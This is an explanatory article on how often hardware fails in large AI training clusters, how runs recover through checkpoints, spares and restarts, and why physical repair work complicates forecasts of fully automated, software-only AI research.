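# Training-cluster repair and claims of software-only automation of AI research

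## What is a training cluster, and what does "software-only" automation mean?

A training cluster is a set of thousands of computers, called servers, that share one fast network and work together to train a single AI model. Most of the arithmetic happens on chips called GPUs (graphics processing units), usually eight to a server. The largest clusters have hundreds of thousands of GPUs, and faults are routine at that size. Meta trained Llama 3, the language model it released in 2024, on 16,384 GPUs. A failure occurred about every three hours during that training, according to *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling*, a study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. When a part breaks permanently, a person still has to go and replace it.

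Some people in the field nonetheless expect that AI research will soon need no people. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark puts the probability of "no-human-involved AI R&D" by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. By this he means an AI system that could plausibly build its own successor unaided. OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it aims to build an automated AI researcher. The company has set March 2028 as the date, according to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop at Georgetown University.

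The benchmarks Clark assembles all test work done at a keyboard: fixing bugs, reproducing papers, tuning small models and speeding up training code. Clark does mention the "slow-moving physical world", with drug trials as the example, but a loose cable in a data centre is also part of that world. Whether such faults are a problem for the forecast depends on what physical work a cluster needs people to do, and on what the forecasters mean by AI research.

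### From chip to building

Each GPU has its own high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and holds the numbers the chip is working on. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), by the Korean software company Lablup, documents a fairly small cluster in unusual detail. Lablup helped run the cluster's 63 servers, 60 for training and three as spares. Each server had eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs, with 192 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory per GPU, and about two terabytes of ordinary memory.

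A dedicated link inside each server moved data among its GPUs at 1.8 terabytes a second. Each server exchanged data with the others through eight 400-gigabit-per-second network ports. The cluster had 504 of these ports for this network alone, and a cable or connector could fail at any of them. Two other, physically separate networks carried storage traffic and management commands.

Servers are mounted in racks, and in the newest designs a rack works almost as a single machine. Microsoft's *Inside the world's most powerful AI datacenter* describes racks at the company's Fairwater site in Wisconsin that each hold 72 GPUs, with 14 terabytes of memory that any of the GPUs can access.

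Switches, the boxes that route data between machines, then join the racks in layers. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta does this for clusters too big for one building. One layer of switches connects the GPUs in a rack, the next connects the racks in a zone, a third connects the zones in a building, and a mesh of links connects the buildings. Compared with the delay between two GPUs in the same rack, the delay is 7 times longer between racks in a zone, 15 times longer between zones and 30 times longer between buildings.

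A training cluster also needs a lot of plumbing and electrical equipment. Fairwater covers 315 acres, with three buildings, 120 miles of underground power cable and more than 70 miles of pipe. Air alone cannot cool chips this dense, so pipes carry cold liquid into the servers and hot liquid out to be chilled by 172 fans, each 20 feet across.

These surroundings measurably affect training. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that training speed varied by 1–2% with the time of day because GPUs slow down in the midday heat. It also reports that when tens of thousands of GPUs pause or start together, the site's power draw can instantly change by tens of megawatts.

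### Why one failed GPU stops the rest

An ordinary data centre runs many small, independent jobs, so losing one server affects few of them. A training run is a single job, usually done by synchronous training, which proceeds in steps. In each step, every GPU processes its own slice of the training data and computes how the model's parameters (the numbers that make up the model) should change. The GPUs then pool these results and update the model together before the next step begins. On Meta's cluster of about 100,000 GPUs, a normal step takes about 20 seconds. If any GPU is late, the others sit idle until it finishes, as a Microsoft executive explains in Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*.

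One reason the healthy GPUs cannot simply carry on without a failed one is that a large model does not fit on one chip. At two bytes per parameter, the 405 billion parameters of the biggest Llama 3 model take up 810 gigabytes, over four times the memory of a B200. Engineers therefore split the model across GPUs, and when one fails, its neighbours lack its part of the calculation.

The other obstacle is the communication software. Salpekar and colleagues explain that the standard libraries need a full list of participants at the start and cannot change it during the run, so after a failure every GPU has to reconnect from scratch. Their solution is to divide the cluster into groups of thousands of GPUs, each with a complete copy of the model, so a failure stops only one group while the others keep training. Most large runs still use the older method.

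A GPU that slows down without failing also disrupts training. Lablup's operators repeatedly took two servers out of the training pool because they had slowed down, although both still worked.

A stopped training run can resume from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the training state, instead of starting over. The checkpoint contains the parameters and the running totals that the training algorithm keeps for each of them, and the software writes a new one to storage at intervals. After a failure, the GPUs load the latest checkpoint and repeat the work they had done since it was saved.

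Epoch AI divides the time lost to failures into three parts: saving checkpoints, redoing the work lost since the last checkpoint, and restarting the system. On Lablup's cluster, the software saved a checkpoint about every two and a quarter hours during the main phase of training, so a failure at a random moment would lose a little over an hour of work on average. Loading the checkpoint back took a median of 31 minutes. Saving more often would reduce the lost work but pause training more often.

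*LLM360 K2* (2025) describes the whole sequence on a small scale, in the training of an open model. The developers used 60 servers with 480 GPUs, kept four more servers in reserve, and had hardware problems almost every week. Each time, they replaced the failed server with a spare and relaunched from the latest checkpoint, so training could resume before the failed server was repaired.

### Interruptions, failed parts and repairs

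Interruptions, part failures and repairs are distinct. An interruption is any event that stops a training run, whether or not anything has broken. *TrainMover* (2024), a paper on software that helps runs survive such events, counts driver updates and power planning as interruptions, along with GPU failures. Meta counted 466 interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3. Of these, 47 were planned, for work such as firmware upgrades, and others came from software bugs.

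A failed part is hardware that no longer works as it should. Counting interruptions can badly overstate the number of failed parts, since one bad machine may stop a run repeatedly. Salpekar and colleagues traced all 37 interruptions from numerical errors on a 32,000-GPU job to seven servers. Lablup recorded three failures involving the same server between 20 October and 29 November 2025.

The error can go the other way too. One of Lablup's GPUs wore out without raising the kind of error code that operators watch for. Over about 55 days, its circuitry replaced 254 faulty rows of memory with spare rows. Then the server stopped detecting the chip, and the operators had it replaced.

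Repair, in the sense that matters here, means physical work on a machine, such as swapping a cable or pulling out a part and pushing it back in so that the contacts meet (technicians call this reseating). A great many faults never get that far. NVIDIA's driver reports GPU errors as numbered codes, and Lablup sorts the ones it saw by the remedy that NVIDIA prescribes:

| What the driver reports | Prescribed remedy |
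|---|---|
| Memory page fault, halted processing, or a memory error the GPU has contained | Restart the program |
| Fault on the link between GPUs, or no reply from the GPU's control processor | Reset the GPU |
| GPU has dropped off the server's internal connection | Reboot the server |

Software can normally do all of these remotely. NVIDIA calls for replacing a GPU only when the damage is lasting, for instance when one bank of its memory has used up eight spare rows on errors the chip could not correct. Meta's engineers said in 2024 that they similarly track memory units that fail repeatedly and return them to the vendor once the error rate passes a threshold.

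A server may be repaired days after the training run has resumed on another one, so a count of manual interventions during the run can leave out repairs. Meta's researchers state that the 54 days of Llama 3 training required "significant manual intervention" only three times, with automation handling the other interruptions. That figure covers the work of keeping the run going. They attribute 148 of the interruptions to faulty GPUs, and technicians very likely worked on more than three machines in that time. The software probably set the bad servers aside, and people dealt with them later, outside the count.

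### Engineers, operators and technicians

The automation in that figure consists of programs, written by engineers, that detect a fault, isolate the server and restart the run. Salpekar and colleagues, for example, built a tool that collects data from every GPU every few seconds and identifies the one the others are waiting for. These engineers can work from anywhere with a connection to the cluster.

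Software-only automation can also cover the work of the operators who watch a run and step in when the software cannot cope. Much of that work is diagnosing faults. In one case at Meta, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion suddenly jumped to enormous values. The cause was silent data corruption, a hardware fault that gives wrong results without raising an error. Meta's staff used the position of those parameters in the model to trace the server that held them, then confirmed the fault with diagnostic tools. Investigations of this kind took from several hours to several days. Nobody had to open a server to find the fault, although somebody may have had to open one afterwards.

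In practice one person often fills both roles. Toner and colleagues list a research engineer's typical tasks as including both writing the code for an experiment and monitoring the experiment to keep it from crashing.

Technicians work on site. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026) gives a fair idea of their routine by listing the jobs that Meta is trying out on robots: swapping network cables, reseating hardware, restarting servers and cutting power to equipment. Software can usually reboot a server, but presumably some machines hang so badly that they no longer respond to remote commands, and a person has to go and press the button.

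The people who keep a training cluster running often work for different employers. Five organisations ran the cluster in Lablup's study: SK Telecom handled cloud operations, Upstage developed the model, Lablup supplied the scheduling software, NVIDIA supplied the hardware and VAST Data supplied the storage. Counting only Upstage's AI researchers would miss most of the work that kept its training run going. Toner and colleagues exclude hardware management from the "core functions" of AI R&D, but other writers draw that boundary differently.

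### What "software-only" means

Software-only automation means that AI does all the non-physical work of AI research while the stock of hardware stays fixed. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives the fullest statement of the idea in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Its argument rests on two assumptions.

The first concerns labour. Forethought imagines AI systems that can replace any remote research and development worker at the leading AI companies. These systems would do any job a person could do from home, so they would replace the engineer who writes recovery software and the operator who watches the run, but not the technician, who has to work on site.

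The second assumption holds computing power constant, so all progress has to come from better software, such as new model designs, training methods and data. Forethought says that hardware would probably keep growing, but it makes this assumption to answer the objection that chip factories are too slow to allow very fast AI progress. If progress could speed up with no new chips, slow factories would not prevent it.

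A toy calculation in the same report shows how that might happen. Suppose the hardware can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers. Ideas get harder to find, so the next doubling requires three papers, but two researchers write those in a month and a half. If each doubling keeps requiring 1.5 times as many papers as the last, each takes three quarters as long as the one before, and infinitely many doublings would fit within eight months. Forethought calls such accelerating progress a software intelligence explosion. If each doubling instead requires three times as many papers as the last, the second takes three months and the third four and a half, and progress keeps slowing.

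Hardware wears out, so a company that neither buys nor repairs GPUs has a shrinking stock, not the constant one used in this calculation. To keep the stock constant, someone has to change cables, reseat parts and fit replacements, and the assumption about labour doesn't cover that work. Forethought examines two main obstacles, the limited computing power for experiments and the months a training run takes, and upkeep is not one of them.

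In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra separates AI research from AI production, and her definition of production has room for cluster repair because it includes everything that goes into making and running AI systems. Clark's phrase "no-human-involved" is ambiguous. It could describe a company in which AI does all the research but technicians still work in the data center, or one with no people on site.

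The gap matters more over longer periods. At the rate Meta recorded for Llama 3, a cluster of 16,384 GPUs would have about 1,900 unexpected interruptions over the eight months of the toy calculation, and some of them would leave a broken part in a rack.

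## How often does hardware fail during large training runs?

The best-known count of failures comes from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, which reports 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days of training on up to 16,384 GPUs, or nearly eight a day. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of them, and errors in the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory caused another 72. The next most common causes were software bugs (54), network switches and cables (35) and unplanned maintenance on individual servers (32). Ordinary server parts caused few interruptions, with three from power supplies and two each from processors, main memory and chassis.

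The percentages in that table add up to only 94.9, although the counts correctly add up to 419. The error is in the top row, where 148 of 419 is 35.3%, not the printed 30.1%. It carries over into the statement that GPU problems of all kinds made up 58.7% of unexpected interruptions. The correct share, based on the counts, is 268 of 419, or 64%. Other publications repeat the wrong figure, including Data Center Dynamics' *Meta report details hundreds of GPU and HBM3 related interruptions* and *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), a paper on network faults.

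Meta's figure of 78% for all hardware also looks low. Excluding only software bugs, software dependencies and timeouts of unknown cause leaves 356 interruptions, or 85% of the total. Meta does not list the rows behind its 78%, so it may have counted fewer categories as hardware.

Dividing interruptions by the number of servers makes clusters of different sizes comparable. Meta had 2,048 servers with eight GPUs each, so 419 interruptions in 54 days comes to 3.8 per 1,000 servers a day. The true rate may be somewhat higher because Meta also ran the model on about 8,000 GPUs, and any of the 54 days spent at that size would lower the average number of servers in use.

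### How the causes changed at Meta

Salpekar and colleagues at Meta have since published a second count, for a recurring training job on about 32,000 GPUs. They report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, about 40% below the Llama 3 rate, and again attribute 78% to hardware. They do not state how long the job ran, but they list 678 unexpected interruptions, which would take about ten weeks on 4,000 servers at that rate.

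The table below compares the main causes. The figures in brackets are daily rates per 1,000 servers, calculated from the counts.

| Cause of interruption | Llama 3 | 32,000-GPU job |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 (1.34) | 50 (0.17) |
| GPU high-bandwidth memory | 72 (0.65) | 155 (0.53) |
| Devices on the server's internal connection (PCIe) | no such row | 122 (0.41) |
| Software bug | 54 (0.49) | 48 (0.16) |
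| Network switch or cable | 35 (0.32) | 36 (0.12) |
| Unplanned server maintenance | 32 (0.29) | 42 (0.14) |
| Communication timeout | 7 (0.06) | 61 (0.21) |
| Numerical errors, including silent data corruption | 6 (0.05) | 37 (0.13) |
| Solid-state drive | 3 (0.03) | 30 (0.10) |
| All unexpected interruptions | 419 (3.8) | 678 (2.3) |

The largest change is in interruptions caused by faulty GPUs, which became about eight times less frequent per server. Salpekar and colleagues credit work on specific kinds of failure and "the aggressive isolation of misbehaving GPUs". Isolation removes a bad GPU from the run before it can stop the job repeatedly, but it doesn't make GPUs more reliable, and the removed one may still need replacing.

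GPU memory is now the leading cause of interruptions, mainly because faulty GPUs cause far fewer than before. Memory's share of interruptions rose from 17% to 23%, even though the rate of memory interruptions per server fell slightly.

Drives and other devices attached through PCIe, which connects a server's processor to its other parts, are a new problem. Salpekar and colleagues trace a growing number of drive failures to a bug in the drives' firmware, or built-in software, that left them able to read data but not write it. These failures appear in the count as broken hardware, but a firmware update might fix them. The job also had 39 faults in the operating system's core, which engineers usually fixed by rebooting the server.

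The two tables do not have the same rows, so some of the changes may come from sorting the same faults differently. Salpekar and colleagues compare their job with an unnamed "previous version". Llama 3 fits the description, since faulty GPUs were its top cause of failures.

### What happens at 100,000 GPUs

If the rate of 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day held on a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, its 12,500 servers would have about 29 interruptions a day, or one every 50 minutes. Salpekar and colleagues, however, give one failure every 18 minutes at that size. That is 80 a day, or 6.4 per 1,000 servers, nearly three times the rate of their 32,000-GPU job.

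The paper does not explain the gap. It first calls the 18-minute figure an estimate from the team's own studies, then later attributes it to production data. The larger cluster might have more failures because it spans several buildings, with more network equipment between the GPUs, or because it was newer. "Failure" may also cover events that the count of interruptions leaves out. These explanations are guesses, but the difference matters because the case for Meta's new way of recovering from failures is much stronger if they come every 18 minutes than if they come every 50.

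Lablup quotes an estimate by Erben and colleagues that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure roughly every 30 minutes, which lies between the other two figures. Scaling the Llama 3 failure rate to that cluster size gives almost exactly the same interval.

### Counts from other clusters

Lablup's data show how much the failure rate depends on what operators count. In 55 days, the 63 servers had 17 recorded failure events, or 4.9 per 1,000 servers a day. When Lablup's analysts rechecked the records by server and time, they found 21 failures in 14 periods of downtime. The training software logged 23 sessions that ended abnormally in 1,294 hours of training, some of them because operators had stopped the run themselves. These counts give rates from about 4 to about 7 per 1,000 servers a day. The counts are also small, which adds uncertainty. At the Llama 3 rate, a cluster this size would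 have about 13 interruptions in 55 days, so 17 is no evidence that this one was less reliable.

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, has published far larger totals. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu et al., 2025) reports about 45,800 failures in three months across 778,135 training jobs, or one for every 17 jobs. It does not give the number of servers those jobs used, so the failure rate per server cannot be calculated from these figures.

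They also describe two long jobs on a cluster of 9,600 GPUs. One lasted three months and had 175 incidents, and the other lasted one month and had 125. Excluding restarts that engineers made on purpose to change the code or data, the jobs had 155 and 94 incidents. If the jobs used the whole cluster throughout, the rates are 1.4 and 2.6 incidents per 1,000 servers per day. At least 26 of the remaining incidents came from faulty code, which the system handled by going back to an earlier version.

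*The Ghost in the Datacenter* attributes the whole platform's roughly 44,000 failures to the three-month job on 9,600 GPUs. That is about 250 times as many as Wan and colleagues list for that job.

*The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024) covers two years of running Vela, an IBM cluster with thousands of GPUs. On average, about 2% of the servers crashed each month, and in the worst case as many as 5% did. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from failures, reports this as "hardware failure rates of 2-5% per month". That makes the worst case look like part of the normal range, and it omits that IBM counted crashed servers, not failed GPUs.

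IBM's average of 2% a month is about 0.7 crashes per 1,000 servers a day. That is far below Meta's rates, but IBM's definition is much narrower and leaves out every fault that slows a server without crashing it. In one case, a job on 768 GPUs suddenly ran almost three times slower because a power fault made one of its 96 servers throttle its GPUs. The definition also leaves out the most common fault on Vela, a PCIe link that drops to a lower speed, which a reset fixes at least 95% of the time. The narrow definition is an advantage for estimating repairs, because the main cause of IBM's crashes was failure of the board that carries the GPUs, which a restart cannot fix.

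*Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, gives failure rates for several older runs. The developers of BLOOM, an open language model, had one or two GPU failures a week on 384 GPUs. The operators of Acme, a cluster with more than 1,000 GPUs in use for training, reported a failure every one or two days. Meta recorded over 40 interruptions in two weeks while training OPT-175B, a predecessor of Llama, on 992 GPUs. *TrainMover* cites a figure from Meta of 7.9 hours between failures for a job on 1,024 GPUs.

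The next table puts all of these on one scale, assuming eight GPUs to a server.

| Run or cluster | Servers | What the operators counted | Per 1,000 servers a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3 | 2,048 | Unexpected interruptions | 3.8 |
| Meta, 32,000 GPUs | about 4,000 | Unexpected interruptions | 2.3 |
| Meta, 100,000 GPUs | about 12,500 | Failures | 6.4 |
| Meta, 1,024 GPUs | 128 | Failures | 24 |
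| Meta, OPT-175B | 124 | Interruptions of any kind | over 23 |
| ByteDance, three-month job | 1,200 | Incidents, without deliberate restarts | 1.4 |
| ByteDance, one-month job | 1,200 | Incidents, without deliberate restarts | 2.6 |
| Korean cluster, 504 GPUs | 63 | Downtimes, failures or abnormal endings | 4–7 |
| BLOOM | 48 | GPU failures | 3–6 |
| Acme | about 125 | Failures | 4–8 |
| IBM, Vela | not stated | Server crashes | 0.7 |

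Apart from IBM's crashes and two of the Meta jobs, the rates range from about 1.4 to 8. The rates show no clear trend with cluster size. A large cluster fails more often than a small one mainly because it has more servers, and the table gives little reason to think that individual servers are less reliable in larger clusters.

The two Meta jobs with rates above 20 are hard to explain. At the Llama 3 rate, a job on 1,024 GPUs should fail about every two days, not every 7.9 hours. The OPT-175B figure includes infrastructure problems and outside causes as well as broken hardware, and Meta's engineers may have become much better at keeping bad servers out of their runs. A rate from one cluster can be several times too high or too low for another, even within the same company.

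### Which parts fail

Operators also differ on which component fails most often. At Lablup it was NVLink, the direct connection between the GPUs in a server, which was involved in five of the 17 failures. Lablup also reproduces a breakdown of failures in ByteDance clusters with more than 10,000 GPUs, where NVLink errors made up under 2% and memory errors 39%. Lablup attributes the difference to monitoring methods, the length of the observation period and the mix of jobs.

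Studies disagree most sharply about memory. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) analyses two and a half years of errors on Delta, a cluster with 1,168 NVIDIA GPUs of three types. GPU memory there went more than 30 times longer between errors than the rest of the GPU hardware. At Meta, memory caused three times as many interruptions as faulty GPU processors in the 32,000-GPU job. The Delta figure counts errors that the GPUs logged, whether or not they stopped a job, while Meta's counts only events that stopped training. Even so, a stock of spare parts planned from one study would be wrong for the other cluster.

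### What a count of stopped jobs leaves out

Nearly all of these figures count stopped jobs, so they overstate how many machines need repair when a few bad ones cause many of the stops. On Lablup's cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times a server was left out of a training session, in many cases because operators had deliberately set it aside. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025), on a small language model, reports that machines that had failed before were more likely to fail again, even after repair, and that the developers excluded them from large runs.

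A server removed from a training job may not be broken. When ByteDance's system cannot identify which servers are faulty, it removes a whole group, for example eight, although usually only one or two are bad. Wan and colleagues accept removing healthy servers because the job resumes sooner.

An error message doesn't prove that hardware is broken. The most common symptom on ByteDance's platform, seen in 36% of incidents, was an error in CUDA, the NVIDIA software that lets programs use the GPU. Wan and colleagues looked more closely at one month of jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs. Mistakes in the engineers' own code caused 41 of the 62 crashes in which a program tried to use memory it wasn't allowed to access, and the infrastructure caused the other 21. The infrastructure also caused 21 of the 26 cases in which a job froze.

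Counts of stopped jobs also miss machines that are failing slowly. Lablup cites a study by Wu and colleagues of clusters with over 10,000 GPUs, where a lagging server had slowed 59% of the jobs that used 512 to 1,024 GPUs. Some of those servers will have had hardware faults that needed repair. Others were probably slow without being faulty, since another study Lablup cites attributes most of the lag to uneven division of the work and routine clearing of memory.

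Few companies publish data on hardware failures. Meta and ByteDance supply most of the detailed counts, and none of those above comes from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI, which run some of the largest clusters. The published figures may also make the industry look more reliable than it is. Wan and colleagues and Salpekar and colleagues each wrote their paper to present a recovery system, and a company whose cluster kept breaking down would have less reason to describe it.

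### New clusters and new kinds of rack

Hardware tends to fail more often when it is new. Microsoft's *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster of just over 1,600 AI chips, early in their commercial life, that averaged 5.5 disruptions a day in its first phase. For jobs on more than 1,440 chips, the median time between failures was 2.67 hours. Llama 3's training ran slightly longer between interruptions on 11 times as many chips.

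The longest a large job ran without failing then rose from 24 hours in March 2025 to 80 hours in July, although it fell back to 26 hours in May. The chips may have improved much less than this suggests. Many jobs had been failing in their first 5 to 20 minutes, a sign that some servers were already faulty when the job started, so the researchers began to test every server before use and hold back any that performed poorly. *SIGMA* also mentions a 75-day run with only one "stability" incident, but that term refers to the model's calculations going wrong, not to hardware failures.

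Reka, which trained its models on rented clusters, saw a similar pattern. *Reka Core, Flash, and Edge* (2024) compares weekly server failures at four unnamed providers, separating the first weeks after handover from the later, stable period. Many clusters behaved very differently in the two periods. Reka found that the most important factor was whether earlier customers had already exposed a cluster's faults by running large training jobs on it. A failure rate from a stable cluster like Meta's is therefore a poor guide to the first months of a new one, and AI companies keep bringing new clusters into service.

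All the rates above come from conventional servers or from systems whose design is not specified, while NVIDIA's recent systems are liquid-cooled racks. Suppliers had trouble building the first of these, the GB200. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GB200 production ramps up after suppliers tackle AI server overheating* lists overheating, leaking coolant, software bugs and faulty connections between chips, which the suppliers had reportedly solved by the time shipments began in early 2025. It is hard to infer from this how often the racks fail in use, and no operator seems to have published a count of interruptions for them.

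When such counts appear, they will not be directly comparable with the older ones. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026) describes the GB300, the successor to the GB200. Its 72 GPUs are spread over 18 trays, each a small server with four GPUs. That is half as many as in one of Meta's servers, so the failure rate per server could halve without any part becoming more reliable. Rates per GPU avoid this problem. Meta's 32,000-GPU job had about 0.3 interruptions per 1,000 GPUs a day.

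The new design could also spread a single fault more widely. Nine other trays in each GB300 rack hold a total of 18 switch chips, and every GPU is linked to every switch chip. If one switch chip fails, all 72 GPUs lose a connection, whereas a fault inside a conventional server directly affects at most eight GPUs.

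## How does a run recover without anyone touching the machine?

After a failure, software has to detect that the run has stopped, find the server responsible, swap in a spare, load the latest checkpoint and restart training. No one has to touch the hardware as long as a working spare is available.

*Unicron* (He, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports timings for a slow version of this sequence at Alibaba, the Chinese cloud company, during a run on 256 GPUs. After a temporary fault, the run could hang for 30 minutes before the communication software gave up waiting. The job then spent 9 minutes in a queue, 14 minutes setting up its software and 15 minutes redoing lost work, bringing the total to 68 minutes. Recovery from hardware faults took several hours to days, because staff had to find the bad server by hand and reconfigure the job to run without it.

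### Noticing a failure and finding its source

According to Wan and colleagues, software on ByteDance's platform takes about a minute to detect a failure that produces an error message and 2 to 15 minutes to trace it to a server. A hang is harder to detect because the job stops making progress without logging anything, and the standard communication library reports a timeout only after 30 or 60 minutes.

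ByteDance shortens the wait by continuously checking for faults. On every server, a program checks things like the network cards and GPU temperatures every few seconds, without using the GPUs. The system also investigates if the loss (a measure of the model's errors, which should fall during training) jumps fivefold, or if network traffic between GPUs stops for ten minutes. It is slower to act on network alerts, since a link that drops often comes back by itself.

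One stuck GPU soon leaves all the others waiting, so detecting a hang does not show where it began. Salpekar and colleagues built a tool at Meta that traces the hang back to its source. It identifies the exchange of data the job is stuck on, then the GPUs that never joined that exchange, or joined and made no progress. Each analysis takes less than five seconds, even for a job on 32,000 GPUs.

To test the tool, the team deliberately caused about 1,500 hangs in dozens of jobs, each running on hundreds of GPUs. The tool identified the faulty server in 97.8% of cases and included it in a short list of candidates in the other 2.2%. The tool may do worse on real faults, because these hangs were artificial and the jobs were far smaller than Meta's largest.

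ByteDance's system compares what the program on each server was doing when the job stopped. Most healthy servers will have stopped at the same point in the code, so any that stopped elsewhere may be faulty. In one case, the system traced a hang to a group of six servers, removed all six and restarted the job with spares. Background stress tests then took several days to find that two of the six had defective GPU cores.

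### When a restart is enough

Many failures don't require a new server. If ByteDance's continuous checks point clearly to one server, the system removes it at once. Otherwise it stops the job and tests the GPUs and the network. If every test passes, it treats the fault as temporary and restarts the job on the same servers. If the job fails again, it undoes the engineers' latest changes to the code. If that doesn't help, it replays a smaller version of the job on groups of servers to look for one that computes wrong results.

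Wan and colleagues counted how often each remedy worked in 19 jobs that each used at least 9,600 GPUs. Immediately removing a server fixed 32.5% of failures, restarting on the same servers fixed 22.7%, undoing code changes fixed 9.2% and the replay fixed 1.2%. The remaining third presumably includes hangs and slowdowns, which the system handles by removing groups of servers.

At Alibaba, He and colleagues found that a restart could fix 73% of failures. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026), a paper on faster recovery, quotes this figure beside ByteDance's as shares of failures that a restart resolved, but the two don't measure quite the same thing. ByteDance's system tries a restart only after its other checks have found nothing, so if those checks lead it to remove a server, the failure counts as a removal even if a plain restart would have worked. He and colleagues count every temporary fault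 that a restart typically fixes.

The 73% is also shaky because it comes from a single run on 256 GPUs, and because He and colleagues also write that hardware faults required removing a server in 37% of cases, which would bring the total to 110%. ByteDance's figure is the better guide to large jobs, but it probably underestimates how many failures a restart could fix.

Neither number measures the share of failures that need no later repair. A server with an intermittent fault can pass its tests, restart normally and fail again a week later.

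### Bringing in a spare and starting again

When a server has to be removed from a run, the software must find a replacement. At Meta, the simplest method was to stop the job, return all its GPUs to the company's pool and request a new set, which could take up to five minutes. Keeping a few GPUs on standby avoids most of that delay. ByteDance tests its spares in advance, installs the software they will need and leaves them in a low-power sleep.

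All the GPUs then have to reconnect, which takes longer as the cluster grows. Salpekar and colleagues measured 17 seconds for 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds for 98,000, so the time grew twelvefold while the cluster grew sixfold. The first training step after a restart can also take several minutes instead of the usual 20 seconds, because the software has to prepare the data and compile code.

Loading the checkpoint can be slow too, especially from remote storage, so ByteDance keeps copies in the servers' own memory and drives. Each server also stores a backup on a server in a different group, so removing a whole group does not destroy both copies. The system can save this way after every step while slowing training by less than 0.9%.

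Kim and colleagues try to avoid reloading when a failure leaves the hardware usable. In their system, a separate program on each server manages the model's parameters in GPU memory, so they survive if the training program crashes. A standby copy of the training program, already connected to the others, then takes over from where the crashed one stopped. In tests on up to 72 GPUs, this recovery was 3.6 to 6.5 times faster than the best competing methods.

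The time this saves on a large run depends on how many failures a restart can fix. Kim and colleagues simulated large clusters with a failure every 30 or 60 minutes. When every failure left the hardware usable, their system increased effective training time by 2.8 to 5.6 percentage points over a strong competing system. When half did, the gain was 0.7 to 1.8 points, and when none did, their system performed slightly worse. The gap between 22.7% and 73% therefore matters when deciding whether to build such a system.

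### A formula for the time lost

Epoch AI worked out how often a run should save checkpoints and how much time it would lose to failures. If saving a checkpoint pauses training for a time c, and the software saves one every t, then saving takes up a fraction c/t of the time.

Each GPU fails at a rate λ, so a cluster of g GPUs has failures at a rate gλ. A failure is equally likely at any moment between two checkpoints, so on average it wipes out half an interval of work, or t/2. Adding the two losses gives the share of time lost:

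L = c/t + gλt/2

Saving too often makes the c/t term large, and saving too rarely makes the other term large. The loss is smallest where its slope is zero:

−c/t² + gλ/2 = 0, so t = √(2c/gλ)

At this interval the two terms are equal and sum to √(2cgλ). Epoch AI notes that a 1974 paper by John Young contains the same model. The formula assumes that failures are much rarer than checkpoints, and Epoch AI gives a more general version for clusters too large for this assumption to hold.

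For Llama 3, Epoch AI assumes that a checkpoint holds three four-byte numbers for each of the model's 405 billion parameters. That adds up to 4,860 gigabytes, which Meta's storage could write in 2.43 seconds. At one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, a cluster of 16,384 GPUs fails about every three hours, or 11,000 seconds. The interval between checkpoints that wastes the least time is then √(2 × 2.43 × 11,000), or about 231 seconds. Saving checkpoints takes 1.05% of the time and redoing work lost in failures takes another 1.05%, for a total loss of 2.1%.

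For the same model, the share of time lost grows with the square root of the cluster's size, so a cluster with four times as many GPUs would lose only twice as large a share.

### Adding the time to restart

Epoch AI lists restarting among the costs of a failure but leaves it out of the formula. If every restart takes a time R, the cluster loses a further gλR:

L = c/t + gλ(t/2 + R)

R does not depend on t, so the best interval stays the same, and saving checkpoints more often cannot reduce this part of the loss. This part also grows in proportion to the number of GPUs, not to the square root of that number.

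In a footnote, Epoch AI estimates that reloading the Llama 3 checkpoint would take about five minutes. Doing this roughly every three hours would take 2.7% of the time, which is more than the original estimate and brings the total to 4.8%. This is consistent with Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, which reports an effective training time of more than 90%. At that rate, each of the 466 interruptions took up less than 17 minutes on average.

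Later runs have done better. Meta's job on 32,000 GPUs reached 95% to 97%, which works out to about five to eight minutes lost per interruption. ByteDance reached 97% on its three-month job with 9,600 GPUs.

At 100,000 GPUs, restart time becomes the main problem. Salpekar and colleagues found that stopping and restarting the whole cluster took up to 10 minutes at that size, even after a lot of work to speed it up. With a failure every 18 minutes, a 10-minute restart would leave 8 minutes of each 18 for training, an effective training time of 44%. That figure is a little too high because it leaves out the time spent saving checkpoints and redoing lost work. Epoch AI's original formula, with the same failure rate and a 2.43-second checkpoint, gives a loss of only 6.7%, compared with 56% here.

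The result depends heavily on the 18-minute figure, whose origin is unclear. Kim and colleagues quote a projection by Kokolis and colleagues of 0.23 hours between failures for a job on 131,072 GPUs. At the same failure rate per GPU, a job on 100,000 GPUs would go 18 minutes between failures. Meta's figure may therefore come from that study, which used data from two of the company's clusters, rather than from a count of failures on the 100,000-GPU cluster.

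### Training through a failure

Salpekar and colleagues avoid stopping the whole cluster by training in separate groups of GPUs, each with its own copy of the model. In their full-scale test, 12 groups of 8,192 GPUs, spread over four buildings, pooled their results at the end of every step. When the researchers deliberately stopped one group, the other 11 waited for a 60-second timeout, dropped it from the pool, repeated the interrupted step and carried on.

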